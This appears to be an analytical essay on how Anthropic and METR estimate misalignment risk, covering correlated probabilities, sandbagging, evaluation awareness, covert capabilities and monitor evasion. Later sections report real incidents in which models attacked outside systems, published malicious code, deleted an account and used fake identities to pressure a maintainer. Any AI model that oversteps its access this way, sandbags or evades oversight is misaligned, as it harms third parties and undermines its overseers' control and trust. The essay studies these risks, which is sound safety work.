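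Anthropic then applied both pillars to each pathway, listing the factors that reduce the risk and grading how much reassurance each gives. Every grade in its summary is "weak" or "moderate". For planting backdoors in code, the model's likely lack of propensity, the monitoring and the other security measures are all graded "moderate". For poisoning a later model's training data, only the likely lack of propensity is. If evidence emerged that Mythos Preview had harmful goals, the backdoor assessment would still have two moderate supports, while the poisoning assessment would have only two weak ones. The same overall rating therefore depends much more on the model's goals for poisoning than for backdoors.

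Anthropic thinks the model probably has no tendency to start a rogue deployment or to use one for harm. It takes only weak reassurance from the first judgement and moderate reassurance from the second. This difference fits a model that sometimes works around permission limits to finish its task.

Another pathway is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research. One of the moderate factors here is that staff do not trust the model's work without checking it. Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to reverse the conclusions of a project that is somebody's main priority, or to more than quadruple the time needed to get an experiment or safeguard right.

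The overall verdict was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Moderate confidence that the model won't attempt a pathway does not justify "very low" by itself. If it meant a 90% chance of no attempt, and safeguards would stop nine attempts in ten, the model would have a 1% chance of completing a pathway. Whether the risk of catastrophe is then very low depends on how often a completed pathway leads to one, which neither pillar covers.

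### The August 2026 formula

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the structure more explicit. The quantity it estimates is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in Mythos 5 and Model 2, after mitigation. This is overall risk in its expected-harm form, and it is the sum of five terms:

Total = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + pathways not on the list + deliberately engineered misalignment

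The first three terms cover misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and does harm through one of eight listed pathways. Six of these match the April pathways. The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Each of the three terms is a product:

Expected harm = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

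Anthropic gives most of these factors a rating in words, backed by a numbered claim.

| Term or factor | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment: probability of occurrence | High | Observed cases |
| Known misalignment: expected harm given occurrence | Low | Claim 2 |
| Known misalignment: fraction unmitigated | Low | Claim 5 |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment: probability of occurrence | Very low | Claim 3 |
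| Unknown pervasive misalignment: expected harm given occurrence | No rating | None |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment: fraction unmitigated | Somewhat low | Claim 6 |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment: expected harm, including the chance that it occurs | Low | Claim 4 |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment: fraction unmitigated | Low | Claim 5 |
| Pathways not on the list: whole term | Low | Claim 7 |
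| Deliberately engineered misalignment: whole term | Low | Claim 8 |

Claim 1 has no row because it supports several of the others. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act harmfully without leaving signs that overseers would notice. Much of the remaining argument relies on searches that found no such signs, which is reassuring only if harmful planning or action would have left them.

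Known misalignment gets a "high" for probability because models have already broken rules to complete difficult tasks. This term therefore covers some harm from models with no lasting harmful goal, and its size depends on how bad the consequences could be. Under Claim 2, Anthropic rates the expected harm as low because it saw no motive beyond doing well at the assigned task and no evidence of covert misalignment. It acknowledges that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

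Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, is where the chance of harmful goals enters most directly. It has four supporting claims, each more modest than the conclusion:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. They did produce misaligned models, but the results were not subtle, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would go as far wrong.
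- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already drew on these four kinds of evidence under headings such as prior expectations and alignment assessment. The August edition specifies where they fit in a formula.

Several modest reasons can together support a strong conclusion if each adds new information. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a model is pervasively misaligned. Past experience and the alignment assessment each cut the odds fivefold, and two other reasons each halve them. The odds are then 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. But past experience and the alignment assessment both depend on a misaligned model showing signs of its misalignment. If it could hide those signs completely, only the two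 weaker reasons would count, and the probability would be 20%.

Anthropic gives no rating for how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it occurred. It treats this as the worst case, and under Claim 6 it says only that catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The low estimate for this term therefore comes mainly from the judgement that the misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

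The argument about context-dependent misalignment relies more evenly on claims about goals and ability. Claim 4 uses the same reasoning as Claim 3, but in a weaker form, because tests can more easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. It also relies on current models not being capable enough to get right the many things needed to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways. Claim 4 is therefore partly about goals, but it also depends partly on the conditional claim about risk if a model has harmful goals.

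Claim 5 concerns how much of the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment would escape mitigation, and Anthropic considers each type of threat separately. For reversible damage from internal use, the company relies on its argument that repeated attempts would probably expose a model. For sandbagging spread thinly across many tasks, it argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely and that staff might also notice the pattern. Irreversible damage would most likely come from a model copying itself out or running a persistent rogue deployment, which the company also expects to be able to mitigate. It is less confident about stopping harm from customers' use, calling mitigation only "somewhat likely", but considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use.

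The last two claims have the least support. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which largely means that Anthropic tried to think of other pathways and found none that changed its conclusion. Claim 8 is that somebody who deliberately built misalignment into a model would find it hard to make it both effective and undetectable, and would probably lack a motive to try. These arguments are reasonable, but neither would reveal a threat that Anthropic had failed to imagine.

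Anthropic also lists four limitations of its analysis. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise evaluations more often. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four could raise the estimated likelihood of harmful goals, and the first two could do so even if test results stayed the same.

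### Why "very low" became "low"

Webull reported that Anthropic changed its misalignment rating in August partly because of greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month later, counts four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic still considered catastrophic harm from the known behaviours unlikely, and thought the evidence could plausibly support the old rating.

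An assessor can raise a risk rating while thinking that the old one could still be right. Overall risk is an average over everything the assessor considers possible, weighted by likelihood, so doubt alone can increase it. Suppose a company is sure that the risk from its model is 0.1%. After an incident, it is only 90% sure of that figure and sees a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the model and the risk is really 5%. Its overall estimate rises to 0.59%, nearly six times as high, although it still considers 0.1% by far the most likely figure.

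A rating can change even after the period it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, involving a different threat. Anthropic discovered that its February assessment had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. It has since raised its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The rating rose because Anthropic learned of a gap in its protections, not because the models or their behavior had changed.

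### What METR agreed with

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from the company's models as of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The assessment behind that rating considered nine pathways and made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
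- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions.

Only the last of these is about goals. The other two are about ability, including the ability to conceal.

In its October 2025 review, METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A model might have learned in training not to mention its goals, so it could hide them without writing out a plan to do so. This was more plausible if training had penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought.

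The same possibility weakened the evidence about goals. Anthropic relied heavily on an alignment assessment, and METR thought the company was too confident in ruling out that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Recognising a test might be simple enough to need no visible reasoning. METR also suggested that training could have taught Opus 4 to cheat more discreetly, since the model may have had an incentive to cheat on tasks when it saw an opportunity, and Anthropic trained against the cheating it caught. Anthropic could point to experiments in which auditors had uncovered planted misbehaviour, but METR found these only mildly reassuring because the behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger.

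METR nevertheless agreed with the overall rating. It considered hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and was less worried by its doubts about the assessment because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. That reassurance was much weaker for Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic described the model as highly capable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and said that limits on its access could not, on their own, rule out any of the six pathways. The same doubts about goals should therefore worry a reviewer more in 2026 than they did in 2025.

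METR later reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

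That agreement is a useful check on the reasoning but a much weaker check on the facts, because the reviewers had only Anthropic's account of them. The 2025 review shows how much access can matter. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. Anthropic at first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only the finished document would have been unlikely to discover the mistake. Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators, so Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

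### What is lost when words replace numbers

Readers can rerun Carlsmith's calculation with different figures, but they can't do this with the August formula, because there is no rule for multiplying "very low" by "somewhat low" and one factor has no rating.

The phrases also mean different things to different readers. In the standard vocabulary of US intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 20%. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it means anything up to 10%. An invented example shows how much the choice of probability can change the total. Suppose a full catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, and pervasive misalignment would cause one, with 40% of the harm left unmitigated. Leaving out the other two terms, suppose known misalignment contributes 0.01 units and context-dependent misalignment 0.05. If "very unlikely" means one in a thousand, pervasive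 misalignment adds 0.04 units and the total is 0.10. If it means 5%, pervasive misalignment adds 2 units and the total is 2.06, about twenty times as much. Both probabilities fit the climate panel's definition.

The August analysis also uses "low" for quantities that are not comparable. Leaving 10% of potential harm unmitigated might count as low, but a 10% chance of catastrophe certainly would not. And because the terms are added together, several low terms can produce a total that is not low. A reader who sees only the words cannot tell whether one term dominates or which evidence would most change the result.

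Ratings are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but kept the rating at "very low", and only the qualifying clause reflected the increase. The boundary between the two lowest ratings is not always clear, even to careful readers. In its 2025 review, METR agreed in one place that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was "low" and in another that it was "very low". Less than a year later, the most widely reported change in Anthropic's assessment was a move from one of these phrases to the other.

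A company is equally uncertain whether it states a risk in words or numbers, and a wide range such as "between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred" would convey that uncertainty better than "very low" does. There is still a good case for avoiding numbers. A precise figure can suggest knowledge that nobody has, and people may quote it long after they have forgotten the assumptions behind it. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled in about a year, and it came from one person thinking carefully about a single argument. A company would have to estimate dozens of quantities that it cannot measure directly.

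A company that refuses to give even ranges could still explain what its rating depends on. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. For the August rating, this would mean stating how strong a model's covert capabilities would have to be before "very unlikely" no longer fairly described the chance of pervasive misalignment.

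## Are the chance of harmful goals and the chance of success independent?

The chance of harmful goals and the chance of success are not independent in general. If a model can hide its planning, clean test results are weaker evidence that it has no harmful goals, and the same skill would help it get past monitoring. The two chances often rise together, and multiplying separate estimates then gives a figure that is too low, sometimes several times too low.

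### Assuming harmful goals and discovering them

Suppose a bank tests its vault by asking an honest manager to try to steal from it. If the manager fails, the bank has learned roughly what a dishonest manager could steal, assuming everything else at the bank is as it believes. But if one of the managers really is a thief, the bank's vetting has failed, and whoever did the vetting may also have hired the guards. The thief has also fooled colleagues for years, which the honest manager never had to do. The bank should then trust the vault less than it did after the test, even though the vault itself hasn't changed.

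The bank's test stipulates dishonesty: it assumes a thief and leaves every other belief unchanged. For harmful goals, the notation for this is do(M), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. Let u stand for one possible state of everything that affects both probabilities, such as how subtle the model is and whether training went as planned. Then

P(H | do(M)) = Σ P(u) × P(H | M, u)

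P(H | M) = Σ P(u | M) × P(H | M, u)

Both lines average the chance of harm over the possible states and differ only in the weights. Stipulating harmful goals keeps the developer's initial weights. Treating harmful goals as a fact gives more weight to the states in which such goals were likely to arise, and safeguards may also work badly in those states.

Most practical tests estimate P(H | do(M)). When David Rein played a hostile model inside Anthropic, the exercise provided no evidence about the real model's goals. The same is true when a developer orders an agent to corrupt training data in a simulation. But the product rule needs P(H | M), so multiplying P(M) by a result from such a test is wrong unless P(H | do(M)) equals P(H | M).

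For today's risk, treating M as a fact means assuming that the model has harmful goals while the company, unaware of them, carries on as it does now. If the company knew, it would restrict the model or shut it down, and the chance of success would fall.

### What scheming would reveal about the developer

If a current model were scheming, its developer would have three reasons to trust the safeguards less.

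If the model has harmful goals, it is probably better at hiding them than the developer believed, since it has passed the tests and perhaps months of use without revealing them. It is probably also better at sabotage. Testers who imitated the model they thought they had would then have been imitating a weaker opponent than the real one.

If a model today is scheming, alignment is also probably harder than the developer thought, so later models are more likely to scheme too. This matters most for sabotage that takes effect later, such as planting backdoors for a future model or holding back on safety research. Suppose a backdoor does harm only if a later model is misaligned enough to use it, and the developer puts the chance of that at 5%. If the chance is 50% given that today's model is scheming, the expected harm from a backdoor it plants is ten times the estimate from a calculation that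 assumes scheming but keeps the 5%. Protection against this kind of sabotage can therefore be very valuable even if the initial chance of scheming is small.

Finally, if a model has harmful goals, its developer has probably misunderstood something about its training. For example, the company might not be training on the data that its dashboards display. Whatever caused that mistake could have damaged the safeguards too. Safeguards that operate during training are the most likely to be affected, but a company with poor processes in one area is likely to have them in others.

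Such faults do occur together. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The errors may have had separate causes, but a calculation that treated these four layers as independent would have made the combination look less likely than it was. The gap in bioweapon filters that The Next Web describes lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It concerned misuse by people, not the model's goals, but a gap that goes unnoticed for eleven months is a reason to expect others.

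How much these reasons matter depends on how surprising the scheming would be. A developer that had estimated a 30% chance of scheming would learn little about its own competence from finding a schemer, but one that had estimated a chance of one in ten thousand would learn that it had been badly wrong about something, and it might not know what.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer's understanding of its model and safeguards is sound, and a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong.

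| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of harmful goals | Chance of success if it has them | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding is sound | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Understanding is broken | 10% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Weighted average | | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.82% |

One team correctly estimates the chance of harmful goals at 2.9%. Another team assumes harmful goals and correctly estimates the chance of success at 5.8%. Their manager multiplies the two and gets about 0.17%. The true chance that the model has harmful goals and succeeds is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 0.82%, nearly five times as high.

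The manager mistakenly uses 5.8%, which is P(H | do(M)), instead of P(H | M). Of the 2.9% chance of harmful goals, two percentage points come from cases where the developer's understanding is broken. So if the model has harmful goals, the chance that the understanding is broken is 69%, not 10%. The chance of success given harmful goals, P(H | M), is therefore 0.69 × 40% + 0.31 × 2%, or about 28%.

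More generally, if p is the chance of harmful goals in each case and s is the chance of success,

average of (p × s) = average of p × average of s + covariance of p and s

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together across the cases. It is zero if either probability is the same in every case, and here it is about 0.65 percentage points. Averages of 2.9% and 5.8% are consistent with a chance of both anywhere from zero to 2.9%, depending on whether harmful goals arise where safeguards are strong or where they are weak.

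A developer could easily make a larger error than the manager, because people normally assume they understand their own systems when they make estimates. Both teams would then report the figures for sound understanding, 1% and 2%, and the product would be 0.02%, about forty times too low. Nearly 98% of the risk comes from the case they left out, so even perfect safeguards in the sound case would hardly reduce the total.

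Better evidence about the model's goals doesn't help much either if it applies only when the developer's understanding is sound. Suppose it cuts the chance of harmful goals in that case from 1% to 0.01%. The average chance of harmful goals falls from 2.9% to about 2%, but the chance that the model has harmful goals and succeeds stays at about 0.8%. The chance of success given harmful goals therefore rises to almost 40%.

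These figures are invented. In practice, the 10% would be the hardest to estimate, because a developer can't directly measure how likely it is to be wrong without noticing. Its record of errors discovered late is perhaps the best guide.

### Evidence that supports both estimates

Anthropic's published assessments use some of the same evidence for both estimates. In the April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the sources behind its two pillars as "often independent", but it lists tests of covert capabilities under both. If a model is bad at hiding things, its good behaviour is more likely to be genuine, which supports the alignment pillar, and Anthropic is more likely to catch a harmful attempt, which supports the monitoring and security pillar. If the tests understate the model's ability to hide things, both pillars are weaker than they appear.

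METR's 2025 objection about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning also affected both the chance of harmful goals and the chance of success. If Opus 4 could hide simple reasoning, Anthropic might have underestimated the model's propensity for misaligned actions and overestimated the reliability of monitoring.

In the August 2026 report, most of the support shared by the two parts of the risk estimate comes from Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic defines these as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on "to evaluate and mitigate model behavior". Anthropic uses evaluation to judge whether a model has harmful goals and would use mitigation to stop those goals from causing harm, so the definition covers both parts of the estimate. Claim 1 therefore supports both the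 argument that repeated attempts would expose a model and the evidence from earlier models and alignment tests.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less so. Even a complete lack of covert ability would not reassure him much, because a model could still cause harm in other ways.

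An analyst can account for this by calculating the total risk twice, once assuming Claim 1 is true and once assuming it is false, and then weighting the two totals by how likely each assumption is. The August formula instead gives each term its own ratings and has no factor for the chance that several ratings are wrong for the same reason. The extra uncertainty behind the move from "very low" to "low" may informally allow for this, but the allowance is hard to check because its size is unknown.

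### The dispute over Claim 6

Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz rejects this because, if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, detection has already failed repeatedly. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated something it had not detected, and argues that the company takes too little account of how wrong its picture of the world would have to be in that case.

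Testing raises the average chance of success among the harmful models that pass. Suppose a developer could have ended up with any of 100,000 models, of which 1,000 have harmful goals, 900 of them crude and 100 subtle. If 10% of the crude models and 70% of the subtle ones would succeed despite the safeguards, the average chance of success is 16%. Before release, the developer runs tests that catch 90% of the crude models but only 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 90 of each, with an average chance of success of 40%.

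The tests have reduced the share of models with harmful goals from 1% to about 0.18%, and the risk of deliberate harm from 0.16% to about 0.07%. But the average chance of success among the remaining harmful models has risen from 16% to 40%, because half of them are now subtle. Someone who multiplied the new 0.18% by the old 16% would get a risk of 0.03%, less than half the correct figure.

Anthropic partly answers the objection by calling mitigation "likely" for known and context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment, which Mowshowitz concedes is not a strong claim. Whether this difference is large enough depends on how much the safeguards have in common with the tests that failed. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent would probably miss what an alignment test using the same method had missed, but a rule that two people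 must approve access to the model's weights works the same way whether or not anyone suspects the model.

The case for mitigation is therefore strongest where it does not rely on detecting bad intent. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic mentions Claim 1 in its discussion of Claim 6. This is awkward because Claim 1 is one of the first things to doubt if pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz also reads the wider argument as relying mainly on reasoning traces for detection. "Somewhat likely" seems defensible for harms that can be blocked without anyone knowing why the model is acting, but too generous for harms that someone has to recognise first.

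### Tests on a model with something to hide

Anthropic argued in April that its alignment assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview if there had been any. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, calls this the reliability of the assessment. This is another claim about what would happen if the model were misaligned. Developers can estimate reliability by deliberately training bad behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it, but that test also starts with a misaligned model. Misalignment that arose by accident and survived every check would probably be harder to find than most of the behaviour researchers plant.

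In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz writes that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations using relatively simple strategies, if it could settle on them during training before anyone noticed. Mowshowitz was nonetheless confident that Mythos was as Anthropic described it. The two views are compatible, because even if a test is unlikely to detect a particular kind of model, there can still be good reasons to think a given model is not of that kind.

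Awareness of being tested creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic maintains in the August report that it only partly undermines alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A model with harmful goals has an obvious reason to behave differently when it recognises a test, while a harmless model has little reason to. The effect of awareness on a harmless model's behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of its effect on a harmful one's.

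Even for current models, measurements of how awareness of testing affects behavior are incomplete. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for this awareness in transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. The awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit results.

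Ability tests have the same weakness, because a model with harmful goals might fail them on purpose. The evidence that a model would fail to achieve harmful goals can therefore depend on whether it has them.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can carry out a certain act of sabotage, and tests it. A model that lacks the ability always fails. A model that has the ability and no harmful goals fails 5% of the time, by chance. A model that has the ability and harmful goals holds back often enough to fail 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is about 5% if it has no harmful goals, but about 38% if it has them. The developer is trying to find out what a model with harmful goals could do, so it needs the 38% figure, even if it thinks such goals are very unlikely.

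Anthropic's 2025 pilot report gave several reasons to think that Opus 4 was not underperforming in this way. The model's unreliability had greatly limited how widely staff used it and what access they gave it, so a saboteur would have got more opportunities by looking capable. Anthropic had also trained the model hard to perform reliably, which should have made deliberate failure difficult. METR was not fully persuaded by either. It thought a misaligned model might gain from hiding high capabilities, or from misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a larger successor or a better opportunity. And if the training had concentrated on short tasks, it might have done little to stop a model from underperforming on long ones, which matter more for sabotage. METR classed both objections as minor issues that were very unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

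Anthropic also pointed out that deliberate deception could have distorted its findings about concealment only if Opus 4 had shown few or no other signs of a deceptive motive. This argument has some merit, since a model must be good at hiding things to fake being bad at it. But a model that good might also hide its motive, so the absence of signs is not enough to rule out deception. Evidence that does not depend on the model's effort is more useful. For example, METR found from the architecture of leading models that they could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down.

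### When dependence lowers the risk

Harmful goals can also be most likely in the models that are easiest to stop. Training that goes wrong in an obvious way may produce a model that misbehaves often and clumsily. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes behaviour somewhat like this, mostly in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On very hard tasks, the models' outputs were often extremely misleading, and the models sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, though the author had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Such misbehaviour is a problem for users, but it gives a developer many chances to notice that something is wrong.

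Anthropic's account of where misalignment might come from also gives some support to this more hopeful possibility. In its April assessment, Anthropic distinguishes five sources:

- In direct misalignment, training data rewards a specific bad behaviour, and the model repeats it in use.
- In emergent misalignment, training rewards some fairly mild misbehaviour, which generalises into something different and possibly worse.
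- In pretraining misalignment, the model picks up bad behaviour from the mass of text it first learns from, and later training fails to suppress it.
- In proxy misalignment, examples that each look harmless combine to teach the wrong lesson.
- In deceptive alignment, the model reasons undetectably and behaves well in training on purpose.

Anthropic expects direct and emergent misalignment to leave signs in the training tasks or data. It considers pretraining and proxy misalignment harder to detect during training but less severe, because it sees no reason to expect coherent, strategic or covert behaviour from them. Deceptive alignment is the only one of the five that is both strategic and hidden by definition. If most of the chance of harmful goals comes from the other four, a model with harmful goals is probably not a skilled schemer.

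Dependence between the two chances can change the overall risk a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has gone wrong in a crude way, which gives a 20% chance of harmful goals but only a 0.4% chance of success, because the model's behavior reveals the goals. In the other 90% of cases, the chance of harmful goals is 1%, but any that exist are subtle and have a 6.4% chance of success. The average chances of harmful goals and of success are again 2.9% and 5.8%, and their product is again 0.17%. The true overall risk is only about 0.07%, so multiplying the averages overstates it.

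Anthropic's experiments with deliberately harmful training produced unsubtle results, which is some evidence that accidental misalignment would be crude too. However, the experiments cited in the April assessment used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic says its confidence that the findings apply to Mythos Preview is significantly limited because that model is much more capable.

Testing also reduces this advantage. Crude misalignment lowers the average chance of success, but once a developer has found and removed most of the crude cases, the harmful models that remain are disproportionately subtle, as in the example of the 100,000 models. A developer that relies on misalignment being easy to notice should therefore not count that reassurance twice, by using it to lower both the chance that a tested model has harmful goals and the chance that such a model would succeed.

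### The older problem in terrorism risk analysis

Analysts of terrorism faced the same difficulty in the 2000s. Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for terrorism risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between these components. When an analyst's uncertainties about the components are correlated, multiplying their averages does not give the average risk. Cox also considered the numbers subjective and ambiguous, and argued that the resulting scores could not show how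 best to divide a defensive budget.

Another of Cox's objections applies even when the analyst has no doubts about the defences. Terrorists can use what they know to choose weak targets and avoid strong ones, so the probability of an attack depends on vulnerability, which the formula treats as a separate factor. Cox recommended modelling how attackers and defenders respond to each other instead of assigning the attack a probability directly.

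A model with harmful goals could also wait for the opportunity most likely to succeed. Suppose it meets 99 opportunities for sabotage with a 0.1% chance of success and one with a 60% chance. If it picks one at random, it has about a 0.7% chance of succeeding, and testers who sample opportunities at random would arrive at the same figure. If it can recognise the best opportunity and wait for it, the chance is 60%, so the ability to judge opportunities is especially important. When METR tested a similar skill in the spring, Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance, which is reassuring for as long as it remains true.

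Motive and opportunity can coincide even when the model isn't acting strategically. Anthropic considers it possible, though rare, that the contexts that reliably trigger a misaligned action also happen to offer a good opportunity for serious harm. If a model misbehaves in one context in a thousand, and one context in a thousand offers such an opportunity, then independence implies that both occur together in one context in a million. If the same feature of the situation produces both, they could occur together in as many as one in a thousand. Mowshowitz suggests that one such feature is the model having enough leverage to gain a lot by misbehaving.

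If a company's staff distrust a model, they can restrict its access, which lowers its chance of success. If they trust it, they tend to give it more permissions and check less of its work, so a model whose harmful goals nobody suspects may have some of the best opportunities to act on them.

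## What does a real incident reveal about each part of the estimate?

In summer 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that models had attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. One such incident can change several parts of a risk estimate: how readily a model attempts harm, how likely it is to succeed, how much harm to expect from models without lasting harmful goals, and how reliably a developer will notice.

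### What the models did

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The search missed a further set of transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case among them, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and looked for harmful conduct in the 9.2 million that were flagged. This scan found the same four cases, and Anthropic reports no others as severe.

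The same outside partner had built all four tests, in which the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released models.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.
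- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
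- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It went on to break into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

AISI's test was different because the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge, 43 of them with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of those 43. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found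 no resulting real-world harm.

### Why Anthropic sees no hidden goal

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It later decided that it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes both Anthropic's cases and AISI's to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

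Some of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs the original model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so while its plan depended on the internet being fake.

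Anthropic also replayed the incident, restarting the model partway through the transcript with some of the information changed. When signs that the internet was real were added just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

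A reminder to stay within the scope of the task lost much of its effect within a few turns. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the longer the model pursues a course of action, the more it tends to continue, and that this also affects how it interprets new evidence.

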